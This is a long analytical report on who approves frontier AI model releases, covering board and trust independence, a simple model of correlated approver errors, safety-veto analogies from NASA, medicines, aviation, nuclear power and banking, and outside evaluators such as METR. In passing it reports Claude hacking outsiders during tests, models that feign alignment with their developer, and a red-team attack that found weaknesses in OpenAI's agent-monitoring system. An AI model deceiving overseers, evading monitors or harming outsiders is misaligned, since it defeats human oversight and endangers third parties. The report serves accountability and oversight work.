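The SSC's members are more independent than the SAG's, because they are directors rather than Sam Altman's subordinates. But as of September 2026, all of them except the chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Suppose the board approves a budget in March that counts on a September launch. If the SSC has doubts about the model in August, every member but Kolter would have to upset a plan that they had helped to approve.

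California's rule that SSC members must ignore stockholders' financial interests is a good one, but nobody can see what a director is thinking, so it helps to know what each member owns. As a US charity, the foundation must report its directors' pay in its annual tax return. Pay from the company could matter more for members who sit on both boards, because companies often pay directors in shares. In 2023, Anthropic cited this practice as one reason ordinary boards tend to favor stockholders.

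### The trustees and their next jobs

The LTBT's trustees have the fewest financial ties. Anthropic said when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment that trustees hold no equity, don't share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Only one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is still a trustee, so trustees rather than the board chose all the other current members. But the trustees consult the company before choosing a new trustee, and the announcement doesn't cover what happens if management objects to a candidate.

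Stockholders can also put pressure on the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique written before the company went public, notes that some groups of long-term stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. It argues that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. But Anthropic designed the trust so that stockholders need larger majorities to override the trustees as the trust gains board seats.

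A trustee with no shares may still hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, became a trustee in January 2026 and was still one when Bernanke joined in June. On August 4, Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). He moved from overseeing management to joining it within about two months, though there is no sign that he acted improperly as a trustee. Other trustees now know that this is possible, and any who want a senior job have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer one. Anthropic could remove this incentive by making trustees wait two years before working for the company.

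### How much does a second approver help?

A formula can show how much of a second signature's value depends on the two people making different mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that one person wrongly approves a dangerous model. If two people each have this chance, the probability that both approve it is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if one person is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the other does, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes.

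In the previous section's example, *p* was 0.2, and two people with unrelated mistakes both approved 4% of dangerous models. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, this rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%.

The table adds the cost in delays, again assuming that each person wrongly blocks 10% of sound models.

| Approvers | Dangerous models that get through | Sound models wrongly blocked |
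|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 10% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 20% | 10% |

If five out of 100 models are dangerous, a single approver lets one of them through and wrongly blocks about 9.5 sound ones. Adding an independent approver prevents 0.8 dangerous releases on average but blocks about 8.6 more sound models, which is roughly 11 unnecessary delays for each dangerous release prevented.

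With a correlation of 0.5, the second approver prevents only 0.4 dangerous releases but also blocks only 4.3 more sound models. That is still about 11 delays per dangerous release prevented, because a higher correlation reduces both numbers by the same proportion, as long as it is the same for both kinds of mistake. So if a company thinks a second signature is worth the delays, it should want the second approver to be as independent as possible. Eleven delays of a few weeks seem worth accepting to prevent one catastrophe.

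A shared financial stake could do more harm than this, because it might make both people more likely to approve a dangerous model. If each approved 30% of dangerous models and the correlation between their decisions was 0.5, 19.5% would get both signatures, almost as many as a single approver with no stake would let through.

An outsider with less expertise could be a better second approver than another insider. Suppose each insider wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models, while the outsider wrongly approves 40% but makes mistakes unrelated to the insiders'. An insider and the outsider would both approve 8% of dangerous models, compared with 12% for two insiders whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The outsider would also cause more delay. If the insider wrongly blocked 10% of sound models and the outsider 20%, the pair would block 28% of them.

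All these numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure. Shared information, as well as money, can lead two people to make the same mistake. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO read the same report by the same staff, and if it leaves out an alarming test result, both may approve the model however honest they are. An outside approver who had only that report could make the same mistake, so an independent approver also needs some independent evidence.

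### Do insiders with a stake judge better?

The main argument for letting insiders decide is that they know much more about the models. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The people who do this work are the most likely to notice and understand a strange result, which a trustee who reads a long report every few months might miss.

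Founders with large stakes may also find it easier than hired managers to accept a loss, because investors can't easily dismiss them. In October 2026, Amodei answered a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, with a list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. Amodei's examples include strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos and support for California's SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these measures were costly. Anthropic's founders bore part of that cost through the value of their shares.

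Calvin's list shows how insiders can go wrong even when they know more. Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. Anthropic knew more about the incidents than anyone in Congress, but it chose an explanation that suited the company and that it could not fully defend.

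Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic's founders care about more than short-term profit. They are weaker evidence of how the founders would judge borderline cases, where a founder could sincerely want to be safe and still find the reassuring interpretation of a test more convincing.

#### What would settle it?

Companies could test the two views by comparing predictions. Before each release, the company's approvers and a few outsiders with the same access could write down how likely they think it is that, for example, someone will get past the safeguards within six months, or a better test will later put the model above a threshold. Someone else would keep the predictions sealed and score them afterward.

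Insiders' predictions should be more accurate than outsiders' if technical knowledge matters most. If their stake biases them, their mistakes should mostly be too optimistic. Suppose insiders made 12 serious mistakes, 11 of them too optimistic. If mistakes in either direction were equally likely, 11 or more of the 12 would be too optimistic only about 0.3% of the time.

Such a test couldn't show whether an unreleased model's safeguards would have held. Excessive caution would therefore be harder to detect than excessive optimism, so the insiders could look more biased than they were. Companies could reduce this problem by including predictions about later tests, which they can run on unreleased models too.

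Comparing decisions made under different amounts of pressure would also help. If approvers with a stake accept weaker evidence in the weeks before a competitor's launch or a share sale, this would suggest that money affects their judgment. In one encouraging case, Anthropic announced nine days before its shares began trading that it had met its threshold for automated research, as the filings that Zinner describes show. But this may be due as much to its legal duty to investors as to its founders. Studies of risk officers at banks offer more systematic evidence, though from a different industry.

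### How outsiders grade the companies

Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the highest grade among nine companies. OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C-. The index grades safety frameworks separately, using four criteria that include who is responsible for managing risk.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
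|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Seven experts graded each company from A to F against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades. The governance grade covers four subjects:

- the company's structure and mandate
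- how open it is about its whistleblowing policy
- how good that policy is
- its record of letting staff report problems

Three of the four are about whistleblowing, and each expert could decide how much weight to give them. Anthropic's B is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether its RSO is independent. The experts also considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before Cuéllar joined Anthropic's management and before the prospectus showed how many shares each founder held.

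The low grades may partly reflect a lack of information. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). None of the four got more than a D- for governance, but Z.ai answered the survey and still got an F.

One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, an advocacy group whose staff helped write Not For Private Gain's criticism of OpenAI. Her effect on the average grade is limited, but outsiders can't check how large it was because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

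The index's recommendations are more useful than its grades for understanding who decides. The Future of Life Institute wants Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who has the authority to decide, because it could not tell which internal body can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It also wants OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the SAG. That would be a major change, but it might achieve little by itself, because a chief executive who still appointed the SAG's members every year could choose people who were unlikely to disagree with him.

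## How do other industries give safety staff the power to say no?

In some industries, a company cannot legally go ahead until a particular person agrees. A drug maker in the European Union, for example, cannot sell a batch of medicine until a "Qualified Person" has certified it. Elsewhere, safety staff depend on a regulator's backing, a contract or custom, and executives can often overrule them. AI companies mostly rely on policies that they wrote and can change.

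| Who can object | Source of the power | What happens after a "no" | What protects the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authorities | Delegation from the head of NASA | The dispute moves up, and the head of NASA can overrule them | Their funding doesn't come from the program they check |
| Qualified Person (EU medicines) | Law and the manufacturer's licence | The company can't sell the batch | The company can't operate without one |
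| Data monitoring board (drug trials) | Usually a contract with the trial's sponsor | The sponsor decides whether to stop | Members work outside the company |
| Boeing staff who certify for the regulator | Delegation from the regulator | The design stays unapproved unless the regulator steps in | A legal ban on interference, since 2020 |
| Reactor operator (US) | Personal licence from the regulator | The reactor shuts down | A legal ban on retaliation |
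| Nuclear safety committee (UK) | Condition of the site's licence | The company may go ahead, but must give the regulator its reasons | The regulator hears about rejected advice |
| Chief risk officer (large US banks) | Law requires the post | Depends on the bank | A direct line to the board's risk committee |

### Spaceflight

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal in time. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

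Thiokol came close to having a veto over the Challenger launch. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, one NASA engineering manager said he was "appalled" by the company's recommendation not to launch but would not go against it. This power came partly from NASA's procedures, under which contractors certified their own hardware, and partly from custom. But the power belonged to the company, and Thiokol's managers could overrule its engineers.

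They did so that night, in a private discussion of about half an hour. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers kept objecting until they realized that nobody was listening. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

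Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening, he and his colleagues instead tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and couldn't. NASA's top launch officials never heard about the dispute because a manager one level below them decided not to pass it on. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

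The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office that summer but didn't give its head that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Many safety staff also still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused. As with Challenger, NASA expected the worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, and this time it had denied them evidence that might have shown it.

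The board that investigated the Columbia shuttle accident wanted an independent technical authority that would set engineering standards, have sole power to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards in its most critical category. The board also wanted the authority to be funded directly by headquarters and to have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

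NASA adopted much of this. Its technical authorities get their power from the Administrator, who runs the agency, and their funding from outside the programs they check (NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*). Anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a formal dissent, which higher management must review (NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*). The funding has been harder to get right, and 15 years after the accident NASA was still planning to look for gaps in it (NASA decision memo, 2018).

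NASA's Administrator still has the last word. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery before engineers had fixed another foam problem. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight went well. He could overrule them much as OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. But unlike in 1986, the person who accepted the risk knew who disagreed and why.

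### Medicines

EU law requires every drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, who must have a relevant degree and practical experience. The Qualified Person certifies that the company made and tested each batch according to the law and the medicine's approved specification. Managers can't legally sell a batch without this certificate. If the Qualified Person refuses, they could look for a replacement more willing to sign, but the replacement would have the same legal duty and could face suspension for neglecting it.

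A Qualified Person's power to refuse to certify a batch of medicine is one of the strongest vetoes in any industry, but certification can miss a danger that the specification doesn't cover. In 2018, European regulators recalled many versions of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, because they contained a probable carcinogen. The contamination probably began when a Chinese supplier changed its manufacturing process in 2012. Qualified Persons had certified batches for years because the standard tests didn't cover that chemical.

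Data monitoring boards have less formal power. A company that runs a large drug trial often appoints a board of outside doctors and statisticians to review the results during the trial. The company's staff usually can't see which patients are getting the drug, so the board knows more about the drug's dangers than the company does. If the drug seems to be hurting people, the board can recommend stopping the trial.

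In December 2006, the board monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, Pfizer's most important experimental heart drug, reported that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer immediately stopped the trial and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million. Pfizer could have rejected the board's advice, but it would then have had to explain its decision to regulators, hospitals and eventually courts.

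The trial board is in almost the opposite position to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members mostly learn about a model from the company's own reports. The torcetrapib case suggests that an outside body with only advisory power can be very effective if it sees the evidence first and the company would find it hard to justify ignoring its advice.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. These employees are supposed to act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and manages them.

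Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Investigators for a US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in this system in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

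Congress responded in 2020 by prohibiting companies from interfering with these employees and requiring the FAA to approve each one. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reforms had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish people through pay and the order of layoffs. An AI company's safety officer would face the same problem if they had a legal duty to the public but their boss set their bonus.

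Each reactor operator in the US holds a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and can shut down an unsafe reactor without first asking management. Federal law also bans retaliation against nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. The OpenAI staff who can pause a dangerous test have a similar job, but they hold no licence and their authority comes from the company.

Control room operators can't react to dangers that only an inspection would reveal. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The NRC had the legal power to require this, and its staff drafted an order, but the owner resisted and the NRC settled for a shutdown in mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only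 a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to wait largely to reduce the cost to the owner.

AI companies could more easily copy Britain's arrangement for nuclear sites. A site's licence requires the company to consult a safety committee that includes independent members. The company can reject the committee's advice, but must first tell the regulator why. An AI developer could do the same voluntarily by sending the written reasons discussed earlier to a government agency as well as its board.

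### Banks

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required banks with more than $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The post can still go unfilled, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank for about eight months of 2022. The bank failed the following March.

The best statistical evidence on whether a safety officer's reporting line matters comes from banks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared US banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Their sample had 372 banks, but they could establish the risk officer's reporting line for only 85, most of them large. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they found that share returns were about 24 percentage points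 higher than the rest at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

These differences are large, given that the average bank among the 85 lost about 26%. But only seven of the banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points better than expected for an unrelated reason, it would have raised the group's average by ten points. A cautious culture could also have led some banks both to give their risk officers more power and to avoid bad mortgages.

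Some of the study's other results suggest that creating a committee isn't enough. Banks with a risk committee did worse, unless the committee met often. On one set of the study's estimates, it had to meet more than six times a year to make up the difference, and the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some tests did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A director who is independent of management can still favor the same risks, which is a good argument for OpenAI's rule that its Safety and Security Committee must ignore stockholders' financial interests.

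Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured power more broadly. They studied 72 bank holding companies, which held 78% of US banking assets in 2007, and gave each a score based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's
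- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They then measured how far each bank's share price fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical fall was 4.7%. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the fall was about 13% smaller the next year, or roughly 4.1%. This estimate compares each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain the difference. Comparing different banks with each other gave a smaller reduction, about 5%.

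A bank might still have become more careful and promoted its risk officer at the same time, without the promotion causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out with further tests, but acknowledged that the two explanations are hard to separate. They also found that the banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis didn't strengthen their risk management afterward any more than other banks did. That is a reason to doubt that AI companies would reform themselves after an accident.

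The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), which found that neither creating a risk committee nor appointing a risk officer reduced bank risk. It also found weak evidence that appointing an officer increased risk. The study used the Dodd-Frank Act as a natural experiment, comparing banks that the law forced to add a committee or officer with banks that already had one. It also compared banks just above and just below the law's size thresholds.

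These findings are compatible, because the first two studies measured how much power and status risk officers had, while the third measured whether banks had one. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer under their broad definition, and many still got into serious trouble. A law can require banks to have a risk officer, but a bank that sees the post as a nuisance can fill it with someone nobody listens to. Anthropic's promise to maintain a Responsible Scaling Officer has the same weakness.

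A powerful risk officer is also hard to justify in good times. Aebi and colleagues point out that one might have held a bank's profits below its competitors' before 2007, which would have been hard to explain to investors. Ellul and Yerramilli found that stronger risk management was associated with higher share returns during the financial crisis but not in ordinary years. An AI company has the same reason to neglect the role during a boom.

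### Three lines of defense and internal audit

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk using a model called the three lines of defense. The people who run the business are the first line, and manage the risks their own work creates. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, advise and monitor them. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the first two lines are managing risk effectively and report to the board, so directors don't have to rely on management's account of itself.

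*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines model, partly because it is often unclear who in a company is responsible for which risk. The EU's code of practice has since assigned similar roles. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would belong to the second line. If Jared Kaplan is still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, he belongs to both the first and second lines.

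AI companies have published less about the third line, internal audit, than about the other two. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) bases its argument on the risk that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone noticing, and on the observation that developers don't seem to follow best practice in managing risk. An auditor would tell the board whether it can trust the company's process for deciding if a model is safe, but would not make that decision.

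Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, scored higher on its laboratory test once it had a search tool and more time. An auditor would ask whether the testing team was required to try such tools, whether its summary included both scores, and who decided that "before deployment" didn't cover internal use. The auditor wouldn't need to know which score was more accurate to ask these questions. If the answers were bad, the auditor, who had no part in those decisions, would tell the board.

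Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize bad practices. Internal auditors also cannot veto decisions. In 1985, an auditor at Thiokol might have noticed that the same NASA manager kept imposing a launch restriction because of the O-rings and then waiving it, but the auditor could only have told Thiokol's board.

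Several practical questions about internal audit remain open. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what auditors should cover, how much technical information they should see, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should conduct audits. Employees pose less of a security risk, but outsiders have less to fear from the chief executive. An annual audit would miss most of what happens at a company that releases a new model every few months, but continuous auditing could slow down the safety work being audited.

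### Where the comparisons break down

The biggest difference is that there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe. A Qualified Person compares a batch with a regulator-approved specification. Their AI equivalent would have to compare a model with phrases such as "significantly help", so the signature would mostly certify the signer's own judgment. That would make it harder to defend an honest refusal to an impatient executive or to punish a careless approval.

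AI companies also hold no licence that a regulator could revoke. A drug maker that sold uncertified batches could lose its right to manufacture, and a reactor operator who ignored the rules could lose their career. The AI laws described earlier allow fines, and the US government has ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, but those laws don't require a named person to sign off before a release. A company could create that requirement by contract, as drug companies do with their trial boards, but it could usually renegotiate the contract if it became inconvenient.

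There are also few people who could do the job. Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) predicts that few companies will have the expertise to build an AI risk management system on their own. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them and own shares in them. Drug trials suggest a partial solution. A trial's monitoring board needs people who can tell whether the evidence shows harm, and they don't have to be the chemists who invented the drug. Many statisticians, biologists and security researchers outside AI companies could learn to do the same for AI.

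AI companies release products much more often than NASA launched shuttles, which flew 135 missions in 30 years. Anthropic published its safety results for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and released Claude Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later. Frequent releases are harder to check in AI than in drug manufacturing because each new model is supposed to be different. A Qualified Person may certify several batches of a drug in a week, which is possible because each batch is supposed to be identical to the last.

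An AI company could reserve the full procedure for important changes, as Google does with updates, but then someone has to decide which changes are important. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a similar problem at NASA, where shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as routine. It recommended that the independent authority, which would have no launch schedule to keep, decide what counted as an anomaly.

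## Should outsiders be able to review or block these decisions?

Outsiders should review the riskiest releases before they happen, but the power to block them should probably belong to a government that has to justify its decisions in court. No private evaluator can currently stop a frontier company from releasing a model. The US government has forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it used export controls, which were not designed to test whether a model is safe.

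The table lists the options from weakest to strongest.

| Form of outside power | What the outsider can do | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Published commentary | Criticize the company's reasoning in public | METR, for parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Private review | Report problems to the company, its overseers or a government | US government testers, by agreement with some companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Watch the company's work and decisions from inside | METR and Accenture, at Anthropic |
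| Required audits | Examine the company because the law demands it | Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Licence | Refuse permission before a release | Nobody, formally, in the US or the EU |
| Government veto | Stop a release or order a withdrawal | The US government, in practice; the European Commission can order recalls |

This order reflects formal power, not influence. Public criticism that customers and regulators read may influence a company more than an unread audit.

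### When Anthropic has to ask for an external review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sometimes requires the company to arrange a full external review of a Risk Report. It must do so when the report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the risk from it.

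The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can also request a review of any Risk Report, in public or in private. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust had not requested a review of it. He wanted the trustees to request one next time "at minimum".

Anthropic's November finding on automated research shows that the first condition is ambiguous. The rule on external review applies to a *model* that crosses the threshold, but the finding did not rest on the performance of any existing model. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a model that requires a review. This may not matter much in practice, because Anthropic also promises an external review in its separate plans for the threshold.

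Anthropic's management selects the reviewers in consultation with the board, and the LTBT must approve the choice. Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also need reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

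The review then follows this timetable:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve the Risk Report and send it to the board and the LTBT.
2. Within a week of that, the reviewers receive the report. Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.
3. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it.

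The public might therefore see the criticism up to 37 days after the board received the report, and even longer after the two executives made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report. That would help the directors, but the chief executive and the RSO could still decide first unless Anthropic also moved the review ahead of their approval.

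Reviewers comment on whether the report gives enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

About once a year, a third party separately checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic would pass this check even if both executives had approved a badly reasoned report, as long as they sent it to the board on time.

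### What METR's reviews changed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times since October 2025. There is no public sign that any of these reviews stopped or delayed a release, but they have led Anthropic to correct what it published. Anthropic changed its 2025 pilot report after METR asked about training pressure on a model's written reasoning. In its March 2026 review of the report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble a revised draft.

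One outside review examined the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic used to conclude that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that someone who chose this answer might have meant 1% or 49%, and recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely" for a chance below 1%.

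Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

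METR found the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report.

Some of METR's reassurance came from the model's public release, so a reviewer with a veto over that release could not have used it. That reviewer might have blocked a model that turned out to be safe in this respect, which would have been a real loss, or might have made Anthropic produce better evidence before the launch, which would have been an improvement.

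Anthropic's determination about Opus 4.6 stood. METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey, but that correction would not change the determination.

METR's November 5 review came closer to affecting a decision. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have contributed to that announcement, but Anthropic gave a different reason.

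Outsiders may have had more effect on OpenAI's security practices. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2026 test in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It might have done so anyway after the Hugging Face breach. Still, missing monitoring is a problem that an outsider can demonstrate and a company can fix, unlike a disagreement over whether "plausible" means 20% or 50%.

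### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using them and compared the practice to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. By mid-October, two groups had begun or agreed to do this work at Anthropic.

| | METR | Accenture |
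|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | September 18 |
| Access | Six staff with company equipment, office space and internal tools | Comparable to an employee's |
| Right to publish | Yes, subject to redactions | No settled rules on reporting when announced |
| Funding | Raises its own money; AI companies supply some access and computing credits | Anthropic pays directly |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

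EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) compares METR's access to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove material in categories the two have agreed on, such as sensitive technical details. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

This is a real improvement on the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, gives METR's assessment of another part of the August report. Anthropic still had the right to block publication of that whole review. It didn't use that right or redact anything, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the work before the new terms and had seen only Anthropic's internal report.

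Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November 5 assessment were the first serious test of the new terms. Under the old arrangement, readers might have had to guess how much was missing. The new terms allowed METR to tell them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is probably better, but they still couldn't see the redacted evidence or check METR's reasoning.

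Accenture, a consulting firm, will do the work through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Its staff will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and check whether models behave as their developer intends. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can also follow decisions about how the company builds and releases models, speak directly to employees, and report incidents. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. METR, by comparison, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

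Money is also the weak point of the Accenture arrangement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh finding could therefore put both a contract and a wider business relationship at risk. Anthropic would prefer a shared industry fund or government money, but neither exists yet. It plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

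A month after the Accenture deal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out requirements for evaluators, including that they not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people at Faculty who run this project may depend on it more. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

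#### OpenAI and the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
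- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks it.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer could matter most at Meta and Google, whose safety frameworks give directors no stated role in individual releases. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, which is much how *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes it. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

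OpenAI committed to some kind of outside evaluator when it signed the accord, but the accord doesn't require the employee-like access that Anthropic has promised. OpenAI has so far given outsiders access for specific jobs, such as the three-week test of its monitoring and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. It later fired the employee who had been METR's technical contact for that investigation, and the two sides dispute why. An evaluator with its own desk and login would depend less on one employee's help.

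#### Is METR a real check?

The writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the audit. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule for external reviewers doesn't cover friendships.

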